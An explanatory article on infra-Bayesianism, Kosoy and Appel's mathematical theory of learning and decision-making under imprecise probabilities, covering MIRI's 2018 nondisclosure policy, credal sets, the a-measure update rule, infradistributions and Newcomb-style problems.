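# Infra-Bayesianism: the learning theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published during MIRI's nondisclosure period

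## MIRI's private research and the problem Kosoy and Appel worked on in public

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. For an ordinary Bayesian agent, each hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold hypotheses that specify some features of the world and leave the rest open.

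Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published infra-Bayesianism as a sequence of forum posts starting in August 2020. MIRI, a nonprofit founded in 2000, studies how humanity could survive the arrival of AI more capable than people. At the time, it kept most of its research private.

### The 2018 policy

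On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default" (Soares, 2018). A result discovered within MIRI would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

The policy accompanied a change in MIRI's research. In 2017 MIRI had started a programme based on ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They wanted new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small corrections. The work involved writing a lot of software, and Soares said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

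MIRI kept its research private partly to work faster. Soares thought that AI might become dangerous before anyone understood how to align it, and that MIRI would find the critical insights sooner if its researchers did not have to explain and justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares also thought that outsiders were losing little, because MIRI's ideas were still at an early stage, like the hundreds of pages of notes Michael Faraday wrote on electromagnetism. Most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned those notes into a few equations.

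MIRI also worried that work on alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two analogies. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a computation without speeding it up, so publishing a similar result would be harmless. Probability theory cannot classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own results would resemble. Soares also reported that this uncertainty made researchers shy away from whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The evidence that they thought more freely there was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's. MIRI offered no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings.

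Soares also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, would get less feedback from outside, and would have less to show donors. Keeping secrets would also create social and logistical burdens. Collaboration with the few outsiders working on the same confusions would suffer. Researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of MIRI's insights, though this concerned Soares less. MIRI planned to work on the recruitment problem and expected to bear the full effect of most of the other drawbacks.

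### A public sequence in a private period

Three months before the announcement, MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reported that Kosoy, already a research associate, had won a $7,500 AI Alignment Prize for an essay setting out "the learning-theoretic agenda". Kosoy came to the subject after a long career in software, mostly in computer vision. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy recalled writing posts on the forum LessWrong in spare time, getting invitations to workshops, and eventually getting an offer from MIRI to pay for the work.

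The agenda aims to build a mathematical theory of agents that explains what it means for an algorithm to have goals, learn a model of the world and plan with it. Kosoy starts from classical reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards, and looks for what it lacks. Kosoy hopes to prove statements about how an AI will behave in a world its designers cannot fully describe. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) also sketches an alignment protocol, a design for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them.

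*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) describes five months of joint work that began as a much smaller project. Appel had wanted to gather Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models", which are hypotheses that describe only part of reality, into one short post. The mathematics turned out not to work, and Kosoy then found a more general object that had the earlier ideas as special cases. By their account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proof sketches and wrote everything up. Alex Mennen commented on drafts, and two other forum members helped a little with editing. The introduction appeared on 26 August 2020, and two long technical posts, *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, followed on 27 August.

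Soares had applied the 2018 nondisclosure policy to "most" results discovered within MIRI, and had not said whether it bound research associates. Kosoy and Appel worked in the open. They invited readers with the right mathematical background to a group reading on a chat server, where they hoped to find collaborators. MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020) advertised the sequence about two weeks after it appeared, with a comment from the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, who said that the approach aimed to make it "easier (ie, possible)" to prove theorems relevant to safety. So MIRI was happy for the work to be public, but it is unclear from the announcements whether the policy didn't cover associates or MIRI had made an exception for this result.

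In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published on 23 December 2020, Soares wrote that the private research programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the field or the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was that they thought they were moving too slowly for the time that remained.

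In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as its most interesting public work of 2020. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation, whereas in older models the boundary is given. MIRI added that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. The praise therefore ranks infra-Bayesianism only among MIRI's public work, and outsiders could not compare it with the rest.

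Both frameworks bear on embedded agency, a question MIRI had kept open to the public throughout. Textbook models put the agent outside the world, connected to it by one channel for observations and another for actions. A real agent is a physical object inside the world and smaller than its surroundings. It has to reason about itself, and other things in the world can alter it. MIRI valued infra-Bayesianism mainly for its breadth, since it seemed to apply to embedded agency, decision theory, reflection and the problem of combining probability with logic. In 2020 most of those applications were still hopes, but Kosoy and Appel had a way to approach the difficulty they believed all these problems shared.

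### An agent too small for its world

In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after any history. Together, an environment and a policy determine the agent's expected reward. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for that environment minus the expected reward of the agent's policy.

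Suppose an agent has 100 pulls on two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.8 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.5. The best policy pulls the first machine every time and earns 80 on average. An agent that tries each machine ten times and then stays with the first earns 77 on average, so its regret is 3.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a class of hypotheses, each of them a possible environment, and a prior that gives each hypothesis some probability. If the true environment is among the hypotheses, theorists call the situation realizable. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, cites a classical theorem for this case, known as merging of opinions. Give the true environment any positive probability at the start, however small, and the agent's predictions will converge to the truth about what happens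 under the policy it follows. (Its beliefs about what would have happened under some other policy can stay wrong.)

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the realizable case, where results vary. Gelb illustrates this with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that the flips are independent and the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. If the agent initially considers all biases equally likely, then after h heads in n flips it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2).

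With a real coin this number converges to the true bias. If the flips instead alternate strictly between heads and tails, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best description its hypotheses allow. In Gelb's last case the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that won't occur at all in the next run. If it earns 1 for each correct guess and always backs the likelier side, it guesses wrongly through roughly the first third of every run. Its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of flips, even though simply repeating the last flip would produce only one mistake per run.

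In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research, and its first on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy gave two reasons why adding more hypotheses cannot solve this problem for an agent inside the world it models. The first is that the agent has to compute with many hypotheses at once, so each must require less computation than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still, so an exact description of the world requires more computation than any hypothesis the agent can handle. The second is a paradox of self-reference, because if a hypothesis contained an exact prediction of the agent's next action, the agent could read the prediction and do the opposite.

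Even idealised agents have this limit. Solomonoff induction, the best-known ideal of Bayesian prediction, covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. But no program can carry it out, so a world containing a Solomonoff predictor would not be among that predictor's own hypotheses.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether hypotheses that are hard to compute must also be hard to learn. The reader's example used two hypotheses about an unknown function on networks of points. The function returns either the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both numbers are very hard to compute in general. Yet a learner who may choose the network can settle the question at once by submitting one in which every point is linked to every other, where the first answer is the number of points and the second is 1.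 The person who replied in the thread accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial, because it seemed extremely implausible that a class of hypotheses could contain an exact description of the universe and still be one that someone could write down and an agent could feasibly learn. That is a judgement rather than a theorem, but it is hard to see how one would build a counterexample.

Learning theorists had already proved that a learner that only has to predict can do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in its class, even when the class doesn't contain the true one. Kosoy and Appel found few comparable results for reinforcement learning, where actions change what the agent sees next. For Bayesian inference, the best result they could find, by Cosma Shalizi, required the true environment to be ergodic, which means roughly that its long-run statistics settle down. Kosoy considered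 this assumption too strong, because physical systems settle down completely only in thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before that.

### Even bits and odd bits

Kosoy's favourite illustration is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The odd bits might record which computer programs eventually halt, something no program can compute. An agent could still benefit from knowing that the even bits are all 0.

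A Bayesian agent has no direct way to believe only that the even bits are 0. Each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to all the bits, and so does any weighted average of them, so the agent always has definite probabilities for the odd bits too. Kosoy describes this as a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certainly 0, with no constraint on the odd bits. This set is a credal set, and an infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its worst case over the set.

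How badly does a Bayesian do on this sequence? It depends on the hypotheses. The strictly alternating coin is one instance of the pattern, and there Gelb's agent stays at 1/2 for ever. Solomonoff induction does much better. It gives each string x of bits the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and predicts the next bit by comparing the weights of the two possible continuations. Ray Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a program can compute the distribution that generates the whole sequence. With arbitrary odd bits there may be no such program.

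In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered a computable rule that looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. They showed that if the rule never errs on a sequence, the probability Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the positions where the rule makes a prediction. For Kosoy's sequence, the rule predicts 0 at every even position and abstains at every odd one, so Solomonoff induction does learn the even bits, whatever the odd bits are.

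The theorem requires the predictor to rescale the weights of x0 and x1 to sum to 1. Before rescaling, they add up to less than the weight of x because some programs stop producing output. Lattimore and colleagues showed that without the rescaling, the predictor can fail on a pattern as simple as "each even bit repeats the bit before it".

The proof concerns programs that reproduce the sequence so far and then break the pattern. The rule identifies exactly where such a program first goes wrong, so one can cut off the output there. This makes the programs self-delimiting, meaning that none is the beginning of another. As a string grows, the total weight of the self-delimiting programs for it becomes negligible compared with M, a fact Lattimore and colleagues learned through a private communication.

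Fifteen years later, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public proof of it and used a different method that also gave convergence rates. They measured error as the probability placed on the wrong bit, and proved that the squared errors on the patterned bits add up to at most a constant times k⁴ · 4ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of a program that recognises the pattern. Because this sum is finite, the errors on those bits converge to zero, and the proof does not depend on the unpublished step.

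The drawback is slow learning. When a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, the plain errors total at most about 0.7k plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that for a pattern inside an otherwise arbitrary sequence, this total can grow without limit, though only about logarithmically. They do not know whether the exponential dependence on k is necessary. Their proof depends on a two-player game in which zeros in the even positions are as hard as any other single pattern.

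All these theorems require a pattern without exceptions. They do not apply if each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9 and the odd bits remain arbitrary. Solomonoff's original theorem does not apply either, because it requires a computable distribution for the odd bits as well.

The example is therefore a weaker argument against Bayesian reasoning in general than it looks, because an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power does learn that the even bits are 0. The case for a new theory rests on agents with limited computing power, which have far fewer hypotheses, and on agents that act. Predicting some of the bits correctly does not guarantee a good reward when the agent's choices affect the rest.

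### Reception

Readers found the sequence promising but very hard. One reviewer on LessWrong called it a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency, but admitted to not understanding it. In March 2023 another forum member offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did quite what the contest asked, and three quarters of the money went to an explanation with no mathematics in it. Kosoy and Appel now advise beginners to start with Gelb's series instead of their own posts, whose notation is obsolete. MIRI first commissioned the series, and Gelb continued it at a research group called CORAL. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research. Kosoy told Petillo that she had no part in that change, and that if policy work gains time, someone still has to use it to produce the theory.

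## How the theory represents beliefs and updates them

### Credal sets and the worst case

The credal set in Kosoy's example places no constraint on the odd bits. An agent can also use a credal set when it knows a probability only roughly. If it knows only that a coin's probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7, it can keep every distribution in that range without assigning probabilities to them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

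Formally, a credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means it contains its boundary (here 0.4 and 0.7), and "convex" means it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding the boundary points and averages to a set changes none of the agent's decisions, because the agent looks only at the worst case and an average of two distributions can't be worse than both.

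Let f give the reward, between 0 and 1, for each possible history of actions and observations. A distribution μ then has an expected reward E_μ[f]. For a credal set C, the theory takes the lowest one:

E_C[f] = the minimum of E_μ[f] over all μ in C.

A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4 to this agent, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.3. The two values don't add up to 1 because a different distribution is worst for each bet.

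The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value, a rule known as maximin. To interpret the minimum, Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary called Murphy who picks the distribution after seeing the agent's policy. If nothing in the world is working against the agent, it will do better than the value it computed.

Most of these ideas are older than infra-Bayesianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Isaac Levi has defended convex sets of probabilities as a model of belief since the 1970s. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* did much to give the field its name. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the maximin rule for such sets in 1989. Kosoy and Appel claim credit only for combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement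 learning.

Much of the theory needs only credal sets. Gelb's series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, calls this the "crisp" case and introduces more general objects only in its fifth part.

### Weighted mixtures and Knightian uncertainty

An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over many hypotheses, each of them now a credal set. Murphy chooses within each hypothesis but cannot touch the prior's weights. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, the value of the whole mixture is

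E[f] = the sum of wᵢ · Eᵢ[f].

Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, and another puts it between 0.8 and 0.9. If the agent gives them equal weight, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth the average of 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.6. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty between them, Murphy can choose any probability from either range, so the bet is worth 0.4. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) build an agent's beliefs by nesting these two operations, averaging where a prior makes sense and taking the minimum where it doesn't.

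### Why the agent can't update each distribution separately

When a Bayesian agent observes something, it deletes the possibilities that the observation rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. The standard way to update a set of probability distributions is to do this to each one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, use a small example to show how this approach goes wrong.

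A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, with Knightian uncertainty between them. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, whatever it says. When the coin shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0. The agent has four deterministic policies, with these expected rewards:

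| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side shown | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails". Suppose the coin comes up heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so separate updating leaves the agent as uncertain between them as before. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. But if it says "heads" here, its guarantee, calculated from the start, falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

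The agent has forgotten the reward it would have earned if the coin had shown tails. It would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY or 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. The coin had a 1/2 probability of showing tails, so these rewards contribute 0.5 and 0.25 to the expected reward. With these added, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.5. The agent therefore says "tails", as it originally planned.

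An agent that could randomise would do better than any policy in the table. If it says "tails" on tails, and on heads says "heads" a quarter of the time, it earns 0.625 in either environment. Kosoy and Appel leave out randomised policies, partly because these depend on a source of randomness that nothing else in the world can read or tamper with. Separate updating would still fail if the agent could randomise. After seeing heads, the agent would switch to saying "heads" half the time, and its guarantee would drop to 0.5.

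### A-measures and the update rule

The theory therefore attaches two extra numbers to each distribution. An affine measure, or a-measure, is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. Neither λ nor b can be negative. Its value for a reward function f is

λE_μ[f] + b.

The scale factor records how well the distribution predicted what the agent has seen. Suppose distribution A gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. Updating each distribution separately would treat them as equals, although A gave the observation fifty times the probability B did. The scale factors 0.5 and 0.01 preserve this difference.

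Scale factors alone would make things worse. The scaled reward under B is now at most 0.01, so Murphy would nearly always pick B, the distribution that predicted badly. The offset corrects this by recording the expected reward from branches already ruled out. If the agent expected an average reward of 0.6 on those branches under both distributions, A gets an offset of 0.30 and B gets 0.594. Total values now range from 0.30 to 0.80 under A and stay close to 0.6 under B. Murphy picks A unless the agent can earn about 0.6 or more under A, so the agent mostly plans for the distribution that predicted well.

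Aryal and colleagues write the update as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, so μL is μ with the other histories deleted and the remaining probabilities not rescaled. The function g gives the reward on each history, and μ((1 − L)g) is the expected reward from the deleted histories, given what the agent would have done there. The update adds this expected reward to the offset.

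In the coin example, both environments start with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. After heads, both have a scale of 0.5, and the offset is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

The second step is to renormalise so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1, or E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. Beforehand, E(0) is the smaller offset, 0.25, and E(1) is the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.75. The agent subtracts 0.25 from each offset and divides everything by the difference, 0.5. Both scales return to 1, and the offsets become 0 for REVERSE HEADS and 0.5 for COPY. "Heads" now has a worst case of 0 and "tails" has a worst case of 0.5, so the agent still prefers "tails".

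Kosoy and Appel use "dynamic consistency" to mean that if two policies differ only after some history, the agent should rank them the same way after seeing that history as it did at the start. The update achieves this because it only moves reward from the expectation into the offset. For each a-measure, the remaining expected reward plus the new offset equals the whole policy's expected reward before the observation. Murphy therefore minimises over the same numbers as before, and renormalising cannot change how the policies rank.

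With only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Subtracting E(0) removes the only offset, and dividing μL by E(1) − E(0), which is the probability of the observation, gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

The agent updates its prior over hypotheses similarly, multiplying each hypothesis's weight by that hypothesis's E(1) − E(0) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. This factor is how much the worst-case expected utility would rise if every remaining history had utility 1 instead of 0. It has the same role as the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis in Bayes' theorem.

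The offsets also help with a puzzle called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by the philosopher Roger White, in which an agent knows nothing about some claim. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They paint over the coin to hide which side is heads, then flip it, and the claim lands face up. Before the flip, the probability of heads was 1/2. Now it equals the probability x of the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent would have become just as uncertain if the denial had landed face up.

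Suppose the agent holds a bet that pays 1 on heads, and after the flip someone offers 0.4 for it. An agent that updates each distribution separately now values the bet at its worst case of 0, so it sells. It does this whichever side comes up, so it always sells a bet worth 0.5 for 0.4. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to keep the bet has an offset of (1 − x)/2 from the other branch. For this agent, keeping the bet is worth x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 for every x. Selling is worth 0.2 + (1 − x)/2, which falls to 0.2 when x is 1, so the agent keeps the bet.

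### What the update depends on

Unlike a Bayesian posterior, an infra-Bayesian posterior depends on what the agent wants, because its offsets are amounts of reward. The offsets also depend on what the agent would have done on branches that never happened. Suppose the agent in the coin example had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" if the coin showed tails. The offsets would then be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After the coin showed heads, "heads" would have a worst case of 0.25 and "tails" a worst case of 0, so the best action would change to "heads", even though the evidence and the environments are the same.

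Economists had already found that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability r of drawing red is between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent learns whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red for a prize of 1.

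If yellow pays nothing, planning to bet on black guarantees 1/3, while red guarantees only 1/4. If yellow pays 1, red is better, because red and yellow together have a probability of exactly 2/3, whereas black and yellow together could have a probability as low as 7/12. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining bets are identical in the two games. A rule based only on those bets must therefore make the same choice in both games, which departs from the better plan in one of them.

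Hanany and Klibanoff keep both plans by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, chosen based on the options available and the one the agent picked. Thirteen years before the infra-Bayesian sequence, they presented their rules as the first dynamically consistent ones for the full range of maximin preferences. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps every distribution and changes the offsets instead. When yellow pays 1, each distribution gets an offset of 2/3 − r, so a bet on red is worth r + (2/3 − r) = 2/3, as planned.

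One reader of the sequence saw no reason for the agent to put its earlier plan ahead of what looks best once it has seen heads. The reader changed the example so that saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS earns 0.1 instead of 0. After the agent sees heads, saying "heads" now earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might earn nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent still says "tails", because its plan guarantees 0.5 when judged from the start, and naming the side shown guarantees only 0.3.

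Kosoy and Appel replied that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to a subjective starting point. Learning theory measures regret from that starting point, so an algorithm designed to keep regret low should stay consistent with it. They accepted that an agent might sometimes have reason to trust its later reasoning over its earlier reasoning, in which case a different kind of update would make sense. This seems a good defence of their update rule as a tool for proving guarantees, but a less convincing account of what someone who has just seen heads ought to want.

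The update is also harder in practice because the agent has to estimate rewards on branches it will never visit. Aryal and colleagues reduce the work in small problems by using the linearity of the raw update. Because it maps straight lines to straight lines, it creates no new corners, so their program has to store and update only the corner points of each set.

### Infradistributions and negative measures

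Two different sets of a-measures can give every reward function the same worst-case value. The difference between them cannot affect any decision, so Kosoy and Appel wanted to count them as one belief. They therefore add to each set every point that leaves all the worst-case values unchanged, which gives the largest set with those values.

The theory uses negative measures to describe which a-measures can be added to a set without changing its worst-case value. Take one a-measure with weight 0.5 on heads, 0.5 on tails and an offset of 0, and another with weight 0.2 on heads, 0.5 on tails and an offset of 0.3. The second is never worth less than the first, because no reward exceeds 1, so Murphy never needs to choose it and the agent can safely add it to the set. The difference between the two is a weight of −0.3 on heads and an offset of 0.3. This pair is a signed affine measure, or sa-measure.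 An sa-measure may have negative weights as long as its offset is at least as large as the total size of those weights, which ensures that its value is never below zero.

An infradistribution is a normalised set of sa-measures that is closed, convex and complete in this sense, and that satisfies a technical continuity condition. Its minimal points, the ones Murphy might choose, must be ordinary a-measures. Kosoy and Appel compare the negative parts of sa-measures to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear during a calculation but not in its result.

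One can also describe an infradistribution without sets, as a map from each reward function to its worst-case value. For an ordinary distribution this map is linear, so a half-and-half blend of two bets is worth the average of their values. For an infradistribution it is concave, so the blend can be worth more than the average but never less. If an agent knows nothing about a coin, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0 to it, and so is the same bet on tails. Half of each pays 0.5 for certain, because Murphy has to choose one distribution for the whole blend.

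Kosoy and Appel proved that the two descriptions match exactly. Every infradistribution gives a concave, suitably continuous rule that never values a better reward function below a worse one and satisfies E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. Every such rule comes from exactly one infradistribution. This correspondence, called a duality, lets mathematicians do a proof in whichever form is easier. It also connects the theory to risk aversion, which economists also model with concave functions.

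### Is worst-case reasoning paranoid?

Several readers worried that an agent like this would be absurdly fearful. One pointed out that in the worst case a person has a stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses a policy by how well it does in that event. Kosoy and Appel answered that the agent applies maximin within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. A hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, which Murphy cannot exceed. An agent that learned this hypothesis would plan accordingly.

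Another reader imagined an agent choosing between two slot machines while a meteor might come through the ceiling. The agent gives 95% to the machines working normally, with payouts of 0.8 and 0.5, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen. The worst case under the second hypothesis is death and a reward of 0, whichever machine the agent plays. The two machines are therefore worth 0.76 and 0.475, and the agent plays the better one, as it would if it had not considered the meteor. A hypothesis doesn't affect the decision if its worst case is the same for every action.

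But some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, still have a little value if the meteor comes. Suppose goodbyes are worth 0.1 on a normal day and 0.2 under the meteor. An agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would value playing the better machine at 0 and goodbyes at 0.1, so it would say goodbye. With the 95% and 5% weights, playing is worth 0.76 and goodbyes 0.105, so the agent plays. It might still call its parents if the call barely interfered with playing.

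So how fearful the agent is depends on how it divides its uncertainty between weights and credal sets, which the theory doesn't specify. A third reader asked whether the agent would burn the world's energy to keep it from Murphy. The authors worked through the case and found that it would if it gave enough weight to a hypothesis in which Murphy can do more harm when more energy is available. With a more ordinary prior, it would behave normally. The reply therefore assumes that the agent has a sensible prior, which a Bayesian agent also needs, and the maximin rule doesn't supply one.

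Kosoy and Appel also acknowledged a large open problem about which hypotheses limit Murphy enough for an agent to learn from them. If Murphy must choose a coin's bias once and keep it, the agent can learn from past flips to guess future ones well. But no strategy helps if Murphy may choose a new bias for every flip.

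## Environments that predict the agent, and agents that are part of physics

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Under the update rule, an agent keeps following the plan it judged best at the start. Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the same, and this matters most when something in the world has predicted what the agent will do.

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has just seen tails can only lose by paying. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing has an expected gain of zero. UDT therefore recommends paying.

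Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot express this problem, because its environments respond only to what has already happened, and here the payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Expressing it requires a policy-dependent environment, whose probabilities also depend on the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a clear box that always holds 1 ("two-boxing"). Omega puts 10 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing, and otherwise leaves it empty. Two-boxing earns 1 more whatever the opaque box contains. But if Omega never errs, one-boxers leave with 10 and two-boxers with 1, so UDT recommends one-boxing.

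In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the box's contents only after it acts, so an ordinary environment can imitate the problem by making one-boxing cause the box to be full. This workaround isn't possible for counterfactual mugging. Kosoy and Appel wanted a method that handles both.

### The Nirvana trick

Their method replaces the policy-dependent environment with a set of ordinary ones, one for each policy Omega might predict. Within each environment the prediction is fixed. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, so Murphy chooses the prediction after seeing the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, this gives the following rewards:

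| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 | 1 |

With plain maximin the agent two-boxes, because Murphy can respond to one-boxing with a false prediction. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by giving the agent an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana, whenever its action differs from the prediction. If Nirvana is infinite, it replaces the 0 and the 11 in the table. The worst case is now 10 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. It never reaches Nirvana, because Murphy can always choose an accurate prediction instead.

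The trick does not depend on pessimism. Kosoy agreed with a reader that an agent assuming the best case would also one-box if false predictions carried an infinite penalty.

Infinite Nirvana requires deterministic policies. Suppose the agent decides between one box and two by an internal coin flip. Whichever action Omega predicted, the agent has a 1/2 chance of doing the other, so its expected reward is infinite in both environments. Murphy can't avoid Nirvana, and the agent would prefer flipping the coin to every sensible policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat randomising as a deterministic decision to use a random number generator in the environment, so Omega only has to predict that decision.

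### Belief functions

Environments in a set can differ in ways that never matter. Suppose an agent can take action 0 or action 1, and the set contains two environments, one that always produces outcome 0 and one that always produces outcome 1. Adding a third environment, where the outcome always matches the action, changes nothing, because whichever action the agent takes, the third environment behaves exactly like one of the first two.

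Kosoy and Appel therefore represent a hypothesis by a belief function, which maps each policy to the set of probability distributions over histories (or, more generally, a-measures) that the hypothesis allows. The belief function in this example is the same with or without the third environment. Later work calls belief functions "laws".

A belief function can also describe a predictor directly, without false predictions or Nirvana. For Newcomb's problem, it maps one-boxing to a full box and a reward of 10, and two-boxing to an empty box and a reward of 1.

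Kosoy and Appel's August 2020 post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* asks when one can translate such a description back into a set of environments. It distinguishes three main types of hypothesis:

- A causal hypothesis comes from a set of environments, which may include Nirvana.
- A pseudocausal hypothesis is what remains of a causal one after deleting every outcome with some chance of Nirvana.
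- An acausal hypothesis also has no Nirvana in it, but need not come from a set of environments at all.

Suppose a pseudocausal hypothesis allows some distribution under one policy, and a second policy would act identically in every history that has positive probability under that distribution. The hypothesis must then allow the distribution under the second policy too.

Transparent Newcomb fails this test. Both boxes are now transparent, and Omega puts $100 in the first if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. The second box holds $1. An agent that would take one box if the first is full and both if it is empty should get $100 if Omega is perfect. But Murphy can pick the environment in which Omega predicts that the agent always takes both. The first box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the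 agent would have proved Omega wrong only if the first box had been full. The agent's policy therefore looks no better than always taking both boxes, and the trick fails to reproduce UDT.

Predictors like this don't have to be superhuman. One contributor to the discussion recalled someone running Transparent Newcomb on a person at a maths camp and correctly predicting that the person would leave the small extra payoff.

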